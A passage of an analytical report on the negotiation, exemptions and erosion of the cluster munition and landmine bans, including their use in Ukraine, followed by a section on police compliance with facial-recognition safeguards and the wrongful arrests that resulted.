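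King, Dullum and Østern presented their study at the same conference, and Borrie thinks it effectively settled who bore the burden of proof. Claims about reliability had already held up poorly under questioning. In Montreux, a Swiss official pressed to explain his confidence in Switzerland's M85s eventually answered that they had been assembled in Switzerland. Many of the 138 states registered for Vienna were developing countries that had no cluster munitions to defend and saw little reason to trust such assurances.

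The final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. Don MacKay, New Zealand's disarmament ambassador, led the talks on the definition. He asked governments that wanted an exclusion to explain its humanitarian effects, and governments that opposed all exclusions to explain what harm a particular weapon would do. He often asked King for technical advice, so King was helping to assess the arguments against the M85 study, which he had co-written.

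Domestic politics also influenced the result. Britain had argued for keeping the M85, but in a poll commissioned by campaigners, nearly 80 per cent of British adults wanted the government to support a ban. On the conference's opening day, several retired generals wrote in The Times that Britain should give up its remaining cluster munitions. Two days later the prime minister, Gordon Brown, instructed his negotiators to work intensively for a ban on weapons that caused unacceptable harm. France had reviewed its stocks and concluded that most were of limited use.

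Germany, Switzerland and Slovakia wanted a transition period in which members could keep using banned weapons. The proposal failed after nearly 60 speakers opposed it. The American allies did get a provision on joint operations with states outside the treaty, which campaigners considered the treaty's one serious flaw. On 30 May all 107 participating states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions without a vote. It entered into force on 1 August 2010.

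As in the mine-ban talks, the rules of procedure allowed a vote if consensus failed. Just Security (2023) also credits the early deadline, the presence of survivors, and the requirement that participants accept the goal of a ban at the outset. That requirement kept out governments that might have obstructed the talks, but it also left some of the largest owners of cluster munitions absent.

### The exclusion in Article 2(2)(c)

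The Convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out munitions that release only flares, smoke or similar material, those made exclusively for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes a small group of explosive weapons, which must have all five of these features:

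1. **Fewer than ten explosive submunitions.** This limits how many duds one munition can leave. If a tenth of its submunitions failed, a shell with nine would leave about one dud on average, compared with five for a shell carrying 49 M85s.
2. **A weight of more than 4 kilograms for each submunition.** An M85 weighs about 300 grams, and a child can easily pick one up. The minimum also stops makers from relying on very small submunitions, which are harder to make reliable.
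3. **A design that detects and attacks a single target.** Each submunition must look for an object such as a tank, which reduces the danger to everyone else in the area during the attack.
4. **An electronic self-destruct mechanism.** The M85's mechanical fuse and burning delay do not qualify.
5. **An electronic feature that deactivates the submunition.** If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the submunition should still become inert, for example because its battery runs down.

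A maker cannot get the exemption by adding a better fuse to an ordinary cluster munition, because the weapon would still fail on number, weight or targeting. The purpose of the five features, as stated in the paragraph, is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from duds. Campaigners argued that a weapon with all five could still fall under the ban if it caused those effects.

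The definition does not include a dud rate. An inspector can count submunitions, weigh them and examine their fuses, and the results will be the same in a warehouse as on a battlefield. A dud rate depends on the ground, the weather, the gun and the age of the ammunition, and most governments keep their test results secret. Proving a low rate is also expensive. Even if there were no duds, a maker would have to test about 300 submunitions to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. King and colleagues thought the cost prohibitive for advanced weapons whose submunitions carry their own sensors.

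Fixed design rules can ban a weapon with a low dud rate. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon releases ten submunitions, each with four small warheads that search for vehicles. Human Rights Watch, citing the US defence department, lists its estimated dud rate as less than 1 per cent. At that rate the weapon would have passed a 1 per cent limit, but the Convention bans it because it exceeds the limit on numbers and does not meet the minimum weight.

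The limits also suited some negotiators. Germany's SMArt 155 shell and the French-Swedish BONUS, which carry two sensor-guided submunitions each, fell outside the ban. The 20-kilogram ceiling, which Norway proposed, allowed France to keep a missile that scatters heavier charges over runways. No survey comparable to the one in Lebanon supported these exemptions. But if the governments misjudged SMArt 155 or BONUS, each shell could leave at most two duds.

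### The protocol that failed in 2011

China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all stayed out of the Oslo process. In July 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon published its own policy. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded across the conditions they were meant for. Until then, a senior regional commander had to approve any use of weapons that exceeded the limit. The policy was tougher than Cohen's because it covered existing stocks as well as new designs. But the limit applied only to submunitions that had armed, so it had the same weakness as Germany's proposal.

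These countries were all members of the CCW, where negotiations on separate rules for cluster munitions had begun in 2008. In November 2011, the CCW's review conference considered a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have remained legal if they met a 1 per cent dud-rate limit or had one approved safeguard, such as a self-destruct fuse, and governments could have delayed meeting this condition for up to 12 years.

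The United States, the draft's leading supporter, argued that the draft would bind the countries with the largest stocks and take millions of old weapons out of use. A ban does not directly restrict the weapons of states that refuse to join, so even a weak condition binding those states might have prevented more harm. Members of the 2008 Convention would have remained bound by its stricter rules.

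About 50 states and the ICRC opposed the draft. Critics objected that weapons from before 1980 were nearing the end of their useful lives anyway, and that the M85 could have qualified as an approved weapon. They also feared that a second treaty would make cluster munitions respectable again just as the ban was making governments reluctant to use them. Because the protocol needed consensus, supporters of the ban were able to block this conditional rule. The same procedure had earlier protected owners of cluster munitions from a ban.

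Whether the ban was the right choice depends largely on how far it influenced governments that didn't join it. Just Security reports that the United States used cluster munitions only once from 2003 until 2023, in an attack in Yemen, and attributes such restraint partly to the stigma the Convention created. But the American restraint began five years before the Convention existed, and Russia used cluster munitions in Georgia less than three months after the Dublin conference.

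The protocol would at least have made it harder for the United States to relax its own rule. In November 2017, about a year before Gates's deadline, the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, cancelled that rule. His policy lets commanders approve the use of older cluster munitions until the armed forces have enough replacements, and it sets no final date. New purchases must meet the 1 per cent limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds. The policy was still in force in 2025. In December 2007, Congress had separately banned exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 per cent, but a president could waive that limit, as Joe Biden later did for Ukraine.

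## The return of mines and cluster munitions since 2022

Russia belonged to neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Ukraine belonged only to the first, so it could lawfully fire cluster munitions but could not lawfully lay anti-personnel mines. The war has put the mine ban under the kind of threat that some governments had in mind when they asked for exceptions in 1997. The United States has also sent Ukraine both types of weapon and, as a new conditional safeguard, obtained promises about how Ukrainian soldiers would use them.

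### Cluster munitions in Ukraine

Russian forces used cluster munitions from the first day of the invasion of Ukraine, when a missile carrying submunitions hit the grounds of a hospital in Vuhledar. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) cites a Ukrainian government count of 5,974 cases of Russian use by late June 2025. Many of these attacks hit cities, including one on Sumy in April 2025 that killed 35 people and wounded 117. Soldiers have also removed submunitions from their containers and dropped them from small drones, a practice that Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026* (2026) describes as a growing threat.

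Ukraine has used cluster munitions too, though far less often than Russia. The earliest reported case was in March 2022, when Ukrainian forces fired rockets at Husarivka, a village that Russian troops then held. Ukraine does not deny using cluster munitions and says its forces follow the law of war.

### The American conditions of 2023

By mid-2023 Ukraine was short of ordinary artillery shells, and American factories could not make enough. On 7 July the Biden administration announced that it would send cluster shells from its own stocks. This was the first of at least seven transfers, the last in October 2024. Later ones included ATACMS ballistic missiles, which each scatter 300 or 950 submunitions, depending on the version. The administration never disclosed the quantities. To send the weapons, Biden bypassed Congress's export restrictions by declaring the aid vital to American security.

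The administration offered two kinds of reassurance, one of which was a condition on the weapons' design. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States would send only shells with a dud rate below 2.35 per cent, and that Russia's cluster munitions had dud rates of 30 to 40 per cent. Even the American figure was more than twice the 1 per cent limit the Pentagon had once set for its own forces.

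The Pentagon has kept the test data behind the 2.35 per cent figure secret, and outside estimates are much higher. The Cluster Munition Coalition puts the historical failure rate for these submunitions at 6 to 14 per cent, and often more in soft soil or thick vegetation. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid estimates at least 20 per cent, based on its experience clearing the same types in Iraq and Lebanon. These submunitions have no self-destruct fuse, and even the more advanced M85, which has one, failed about 10 per cent of the time in Lebanon.

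One of the shells, the M864, holds 72 submunitions, so a thousand shells would leave about 1,700 duds at the Pentagon's rate and 14,400 at the deminers' rate. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigned for the ban, based its estimate on other wars, not Ukraine. But the estimate rests on duds found in the field, whereas nobody outside the American government can check the Pentagon's tests.

The other reassurance was a set of conditions on use. The agreement is classified, but Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, published five principles. *Not in cities, locations recorded* (Petrenko, 2023) set them out the next day.

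| What Ukraine promised | What outsiders know about it |
|---|---|
| No use in cities | Russian authorities allege several breaches, mainly in Horlivka; UN staff found images of some incidents consistent with cluster munitions |
| No use on Russian territory | A Ukrainian military video from August 2024 appears to show use in Russia's Kursk region |
| Strict records of where the shells land | Ukraine shares its reports with its partners, not with the public |
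| Reports to partners on use and results | Ukraine sent the first in August 2023, after an American request |
| Priority for clearing these areas after the war | Too early to tell |

Ukraine had a better reason to keep such promises than Israel had in Lebanon. Its soldiers were firing mainly on their own country's territory, and Reznikov wrote that the civilians at risk "are our people". He also published the principles, so journalists and campaigners could compare them with what happened, which they could not do with Israel's secret agreements.

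However, the promise about cities did not cover villages. Kahl described it even more narrowly, as covering only urban areas where civilians were living. A village near the front, or an evacuated town, could therefore have been a permitted target even though its residents would eventually return. Israel's order in 2006 had a similar gap.

The evidence on compliance is thin. *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) cites a CNN report that Ukraine's first account gave the number of rounds fired and Russian targets destroyed. The Washington Post reported two weeks later that American officials were satisfied. But the number of targets destroyed mostly shows how useful the shells were, while farmers and deminers need to know where the duds are.

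The alleged breaches are also hard to judge. In Horlivka, a Russian-occupied city, cluster munitions reportedly injured at least six civilians on 31 January 2025. The UN human rights office could not verify every incident there. Russian officials made at least 25 allegations of Ukrainian cluster attacks inside Russia between August 2024 and July 2025, and the Coalition could not independently confirm any of them. The Kursk video is stronger evidence because Ukraine's own special forces posted it.

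If the video shows what it appears to show, Ukraine broke Reznikov's public promise, but not necessarily the written agreement. A State Department official said in August 2023 that the assurances covered the first batch of shells and would probably serve as a baseline for the next. Nobody has published the terms for later batches.

### The Turkish shipment of 2026

In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye transfer its old American-designed cluster munitions to Ukraine. According to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026), the deal covers 47,000 artillery shells with 180 submunitions each, 2,524 M26 rockets and 70 ATACMS missiles. Together they hold more than 10 million submunitions. The M26 is the unguided rocket that Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006. In 1994 the US Army retired the howitzers that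 fire these shells.

The notice for the shells and rockets, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives no dud rate and mentions no limits on where Ukraine may fire them, though the two governments may have agreed conditions privately. By contrast, in 2023 American officials publicly cited a dud rate and a set of promises to defend a transfer. According to the notice, Türkiye wants to spend its money on newer equipment, and Ukraine already has similar munitions. Congress did not formally oppose the sale during the period for objections, and Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said afterwards that talks were continuing, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

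In 2021, Türkiye had told the president of the Convention on Cluster Munitions that it had not transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and "does not intend to do so in the future". This was a statement of policy by a country that had not joined the Convention and still had the weapons. The Convention's members have destroyed 179 million submunitions, which no later government can sell. That is more than 17 times the number in the Turkish deal.

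These transfers have still involved members' territory and companies. American shells for Ukraine travelled from a US Army depot across Germany, which belongs to the Convention. One of the intermediaries in the Turkish deal is a company from Bulgaria, another member.

### Anti-personnel mines for Ukraine

In June 2022 the Biden administration adopted a policy against exporting anti-personnel mines, with limited exceptions. The policy was still in force when President Biden approved a first delivery to Ukraine in November 2024 and another twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Ukraine needed something to slow the Russian advance (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*).

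The main safeguard was again part of the design, as these mines destroy themselves after a set time. Supporters of the transfer argued that this made them safer, and American officials said that Ukraine had promised not to lay them in densely populated areas. Critics doubted that the fuses were reliable. The American record in Kuwait suggests that a few per cent of the mines might fail to self-destruct, which would still leave far fewer live mines than an ordinary minefield of the same size.

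There is less evidence about these promises than about those on cluster munitions. UN News (2025) reported indications that Ukraine had laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently by drone. *Landmine Monitor 2026* also found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). This evidence does not show whether soldiers kept the mines away from houses or recorded where they were.

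No such precaution could have made the mines lawful for Ukraine, because the Mine Ban Treaty covers self-destructing mines too.

### Ukraine's suspension of the treaty

In 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. It argued that it could set certain obligations aside while fighting an international war. Withdrawing would not have released Ukraine from the treaty while the war lasted.

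The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the suspension as unlawful under the treaty. The treaty's text supports this view. Members promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and the rule on withdrawal expressly covers war. That rule would have no purpose if a government could suspend its duties when a war began.

General treaty law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, among other situations, but normally only if the parties did not foresee the change. The drafters of the mine ban clearly foresaw that members might go to war, and they had refused one state's request to use mines in exceptional circumstances. If other governments accepted Ukraine's argument, the ban would apply only in peacetime, although armies mostly use mines in war.

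### Six withdrawals

Other governments withdrew under the treaties' own terms. Lithuania was the first, leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Before then, no state had left any of the five treaties that completely ban a class of weapon, including those on chemical and biological weapons. Five states then left the Mine Ban Treaty, on dates that can be worked out from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025).

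| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania had never used, made or stocked cluster munitions, and in 2015 it had led the first UN resolution in support of the Convention. In August 2023, seven weeks after the first American transfer of the weapons to Ukraine, its defence minister suggested leaving the Convention. In its formal notice of withdrawal, the government said that Russia was using the weapons widely, that no state in the region had joined the Convention after Lithuania, and that it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools".

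In the same notice, Lithuania undertook to adopt advanced munitions with better safety mechanisms and self-destruct features, to follow humanitarian law and to clear unexploded weapons. Britain and others had proposed much the same condition before the ban, but the M85's performance in Lebanon had failed to justify it. Newer fuses may work better, but the notice, as the Coalition summarises it, sets no maximum dud rate.

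The states leaving the Mine Ban Treaty made more general promises. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly said they would remain committed to humanitarian law and to protecting civilians. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country would use mines responsibly.

All five also remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so they have returned to the conditional rules of 1996. Under those rules, an army does not have to fence its mines if an enemy attack forces it out of the area. These governments are preparing for a Russian advance, so the fencing requirement might lapse where it mattered most.

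### The military case and the Red Cross reply

The five governments argue that their security has changed fundamentally. Russia has more soldiers and equipment, and the treaty does not restrict it. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* presents this as a reason common to all five decisions. On this view, the ban binds only the weaker side, which is a serious objection to a treaty whose restrictions apply whatever the enemy does.

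Mines may be especially useful to a small army with a long border. According to a memo from the US Department of War (the Pentagon), mines delay or stop attackers so that defenders can concentrate fire on them, using fewer soldiers and less ammunition. In the first days of an invasion, before allied reinforcements arrive, that delay could determine how much territory the defender loses.

This argument also has a humanitarian side. If minefields help to deter an attack, they may prevent a war that would kill far more civilians than the mines would. If the attack comes anyway, civilians on any ground the defenders lose will be under occupation. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the cluster shells this way in 2023, warning that Russian counterattacks "could subjugate more Ukrainian civilians". The defenders would also be mining their own land, so they would have good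 reason to map the mines and clear them afterwards.

The ICRC opposed the withdrawals, along with the UN secretary-general, more than 100 Nobel laureates and at least 22 members of the treaty. It had responded to Lithuania's July 2024 decision on cluster munitions by urging states to uphold humanitarian law in times of insecurity and conflict. The principle is that such law exists for wartime, so a government that accepts a limit in peacetime but drops it when war looks likely does very little to protect civilians. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions took the same position that September, describing its rules as a "guardrail" for periods of conflict or heightened insecurity.

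On the military question, the Red Cross side relies on the 1996 study, which found no war in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. That study is 30 years old and predates drones that can lay mines and watch over them. Russia's minefields also helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, although they contained many anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. To isolate the effect of anti-personnel mines, we would need to compare a defence that used both kinds with one that used only anti-vehicle mines, and the war in Ukraine has not provided that comparison.

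The study is more helpful for judging whether promises of responsible use would survive a war. The five armies are professional and would be defending land their countries value, which meets some of the seven conditions that the study's experts listed. But a war with Russia would probably not be short, and the front might move over the same minefields several times.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

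The United States now has no general ban on its own use of anti-personnel mines, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in the memo on the military value of mines that President Trump had rescinded Biden's 2022 policy and ordered the department to write a new one. Common Dreams reports that one of the stated aims was to lift geographic limits on American forces' use of mines.

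A national policy like Biden's is much easier to reverse than a treaty. His administration departed from its export limits after two and a half years, and his successor cancelled the rest of the policy. The states that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to notify every other member and wait six months, and they could not have left during a war.

The Pentagon's 2017 policy allows older cluster munitions until replacements arrive, and the Army has approved an Israeli-designed shell with nine submunitions as a replacement. Nine is within the Convention's limit for exempt weapons, but the exemption has four other requirements. The Cluster Munition Coalition thinks the replacements may still count as cluster munitions.

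In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped producing them. That December the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the Convention. Russia was the only other state to vote against it, while 138 states voted in favour, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Coalition's latest survey.

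### Use and casualties elsewhere

Five governments, all outside the Convention, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists them as Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them in its border conflict with Cambodia in 2025. They were also used in May 2026 in Mali, which is a member of the Convention, but investigators could not establish who was responsible. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that the Coalition could not verify allegations that Israel had used them in Lebanon and that Israel or the United States had used them in Iran.

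The Coalition recorded 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, up from 314 in 2024. At least 927 of them were in Ukraine. The 2024 total left out military casualties and the 2025 total apparently includes some, but this can explain only a small part of the increase, because civilians made up 87 per cent of the 2025 casualties whose status was known.

Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and leftover duds caused 117, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Even fuses that never failed would have prevented only about 11 per cent of the casualties recorded that year. That share would grow, because people go on finding duds for decades, but a limit on dud rates does not protect people from the attack itself. Limits on where armies may fire could protect them, as could a ban.

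Casualties from mines and other explosive remnants also rose. *Landmine Monitor 2026* counted at least 6,929 in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2020 but more than in any year since. Half were in two countries that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Myanmar had 1,891, mostly because of its civil war, in which both sides lay mines. Syria had 1,602, after the fall of the Assad government allowed many people to return to contaminated land.

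More governments were using anti-personnel mines than a few years earlier. In its 2021 report, the Monitor confirmed new use only by Myanmar's government. Its 2026 report adds Russia, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran. It did not identify any of the five European states that withdrew as users, so their decisions cannot explain the rise in casualties in 2025.

### What the withdrawals say about bans

Most members of both treaties have stayed. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty as others were leaving, so it has 162 members, only two fewer than in 2021. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 members, because Vanuatu joined six months after Lithuania left. Norway, which also borders Russia, remains in both.

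For years, Lebanon gave its security situation as a reason not to join the Mine Ban Treaty. It joined on 1 May 2026, and the treaty took effect there on 1 November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* presents this as proof that the ban is still strong. Lebanon's decision does show that a country under attack can decide against mines. But Lebanon had suffered heavily from other armies' mines and had never made or exported its own, so it probably saw less military value in them than Finland or Poland did.

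The withdrawals support Bruun's view that bans last best where armies have little interest in the weapon. The five states left once they believed mines could help them resist an invasion. The remaining members' good record is therefore weaker evidence for bans than it looks. No member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions is confirmed to have used these weapons since 2008, but few have fought a war in which they would have been much use. The mine ban did not hold in Ukraine, its clearest test against an invasion by a much stronger army.

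A ban can still delay a government that decides to leave it. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty had to destroy their stockpiles, so a state that leaves must buy or build new mines before it can lay any. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they plan to start making mines again, according to FCNL. Under conditional rules alone, these countries could have kept their old mines and had them ready when a war began.

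## Police use of facial recognition

American police departments that use facial recognition to search for suspects usually let officers treat a match as a lead but require them to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. No federal law regulates facial recognition, so this rule generally comes from a department's own policy.

### From a photograph to an arrest

A search starts with a probe image, often a still from a surveillance camera. The software compares the face with those in a database, such as mug shots, driving licence photographs or pictures from social media, and returns the most similar faces. There is no scientific consensus on what counts as a match, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), so programs differ in how many candidates they show and how similar the faces must be. An officer or a trained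 examiner then decides whether any candidate is the suspect.

The software can return candidates even when the culprit isn't in the database. One search in Ohio used Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images from the web. The first two results showed the man who later pleaded guilty, but others showed the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon. Larger databases contain more lookalikes. The St. Louis system described in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) holds more than 250,000 mug shots. Even a program that wrongly matched only one photo in 100,000 would return two or three innocent candidates per search there, on average.

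Police policies usually treat a facial recognition match as a lead. The St. Louis policy calls the results "nonscientific" and tells officers not to use them as the sole basis for any decision. Before making an arrest, an officer might check the matched person's alibi, tattoos or fingerprints.

Many officers instead show the candidate's photograph to a witness. This is a weak check, because the software has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose a candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and a witness would pick the real culprit 80 per cent of the time and an innocent lookalike 60 per cent of the time. If the witness picks the candidate, the chance of guilt rises only to 57 per cent. If the witness would pick an innocent candidate only 10 per cent of the time, it would rise to 89 per cent.

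### How often police skipped the check

The news investigation *Arrested by AI* identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies.

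This is the best evidence on compliance, but it does not give a compliance rate, because the reporters counted departments rather than arrests. A department that skipped the check once counts the same as one that always skipped it. The result also depends on what counts as evidence, because some officers had compared the photographs themselves or shown them to a witness, and may have thought that was enough. On the other hand, departments that keep detailed records and give them to journalists may well be more careful than the rest.

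The St. Louis case shows how the check can fail even when an officer appears to carry it out. Matthew Shute, a transit police detective, ran a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask who had attacked a security guard. The software suggested several people, including Christopher Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. When he was shown six photographs, he put Gatlin's aside and pointed to another man. He chose Gatlin only after a detective prompted him to imagine the men in stocking caps. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. In court, Shute agreed that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024.

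The Washington Post knew of eight such wrongful arrests by January 2025. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, later listed 14. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has sued several police forces over the technology. Their list omits one of the newspaper's eight, Jason Vernau. The software correctly identified him in a bank's security footage, but he had cashed a legitimate cheque there on the day of a fraud.

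Nobody knows the real total because police rarely disclose their searches, which also prevents defence lawyers from challenging them. In Miami, facial recognition searches led to at least 186 arrests over four years, and police told only about one in 16 of those arrested that they had used the technology. A department in Coral Springs, Florida, tells officers in a message attached to each search result not to document the lead.

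Sometimes the detectives know very little about the search. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that the name came from facial recognition, but told two others only that somebody had "recognized" her, so those two forces had little reason to apply a rule about computer matches.

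### New cases in 2026

Evidence from 2026 comes mainly from lawsuits and local reporting. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a Florence detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud over a face recognition match. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the facts.

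Florence was also one of the departments in the 2025 investigation, which found that police there had made four arrests without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor defended the police at the time, saying officers had to be able to use common sense.

A case in Jacksonville, Florida, is harder to classify. Jalil Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail over the sale of a stolen car, although timesheets later showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that an 85 per cent match and two eyewitness identifications had established probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The sheriff's office said the match was "certainly not the only tool" behind that decision.

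If that account is right, the police followed the usual rule and still jailed the wrong man. Wider compliance with the rule would not have helped, because the other evidence was poor. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, is more critical and says that police treated candidate results as probable cause. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another innocent man arrested by Jacksonville officers, which cost him $45,000.

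The sheriff, T.K. Waters, had earlier said he would throw any officer out of his office for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause, according to News From The States.

In nearby Jacksonville Beach, police obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, at the other end of the state. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer's application omitted a licence plate search indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the area. A judge can check a match only against the facts that police supply. The judge in the Florence case found good reason to think that no warrant would have followed if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

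### New Orleans

New Orleans has tried both a ban and permission under safeguards. Before 2022 the city did not allow facial recognition, but police had used it for years anyway, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the city council to reverse the ban, and in 2022 it passed an ordinance that permits searches under conditions.

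From early 2023, police also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a non-profit headed by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement. More than 200 cameras compared passers-by with a private watch list, and an app sent the names and locations of possible matches to officers' phones. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?*, the live watch list holds about 250 people, including some wanted by the police and others whom Project NOLA itself considers violent criminals.

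| What the 2022 ordinance required | What happened with the live alerts |
|---|---|
| Police search only for specific suspects in violent crimes | At least four of the people arrested faced only non-violent charges |
| No use as a general surveillance tool | Cameras scanned everyone who walked past |
| A state centre compares a still image, and at least two trained examiners agree on any match | Software sent possible matches directly to officers |
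| Police report their searches to the city council | Their reports included none of these cases |

Strict conditions on the permitted route had given officers a reason to look for another way to use facial recognition. Investigators complained that the permitted route was slow and often found nobody, and city records show only one case since October 2022 in which it helped lead to an arrest. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests with its cameras, but outsiders cannot check that number or find out how many of the matches were wrong.

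The city's chief prosecutor, Jason Williams, argued that the police had not broken the ordinance. They neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde, so in his view an alert was like a call from a neighbour who had seen a crime. This argument is less convincing because the police did more than receive tips. In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde pictures and asked for help. Project NOLA suggested a name, and after police obtained a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watch list. The cameras detected him a few days later. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition.

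The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 after a captain flagged them as a potential problem. The newspaper had begun requesting records about them in February. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she later told council members she wanted the alerts back, though she had concluded that they probably violated the ordinance. At first the pause changed less than it seemed to, because Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email.

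Kirkpatrick also opened a review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong. Meanwhile, the council considered legalising the system. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program* describes a proposal that would have let the police or a contractor use live facial recognition in public places, but not for immigration enforcement. The sponsor withdrew the proposal in August 2025.

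Late that year, council members still wanted clearer answers about how police had used the alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. The 2022 rules remained in force, and officers could again watch the cameras remotely but without the alerts. By then, New Orleans police had departed from a ban and, in their chief's view, probably from a set of conditions as well.

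### Detroit after Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had returned hundreds of candidates, and a trained examiner working for the state of Michigan mistakenly picked him out. She later explained in detail how well his lips and facial hair matched the thief's. The state police say they rely on local investigators to corroborate such leads, so people at each stage could leave the checking to someone else.

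In a settlement announced in June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to require officers to collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant to arrest someone the software suggested. According to Yu and Wessler, a photo line-up does not satisfy this rule, and Indiana has enacted a similar protection. The rule improves on the usual policy because it specifies what does not count as corroboration, and a similar rule might have kept Richardson out of jail in Jacksonville.

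There is little public evidence on whether Detroit's officers follow the rule. The ACLU's list includes three wrongful arrests in the city, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement, which is encouraging but could easily be luck. If such arrests became known at a steady rate of three every five years, about 30 per cent of two-year periods would have none. Cases can also take years to become public, as Kimberlee Williams's did. A published count of warrant applications, along with the independent evidence in each, would be a much better test.

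### How bans have fared

In 2024, The Washington Post counted at least 21 cities and counties, plus the state of Vermont, that had banned police use of facial recognition. Officers in San Francisco and Austin repeatedly evaded their local bans by covertly asking neighbouring forces to run searches, according to the newspaper's summary of its work for the Online Journalism Awards. Austin has since rewritten its policy to forbid such requests.

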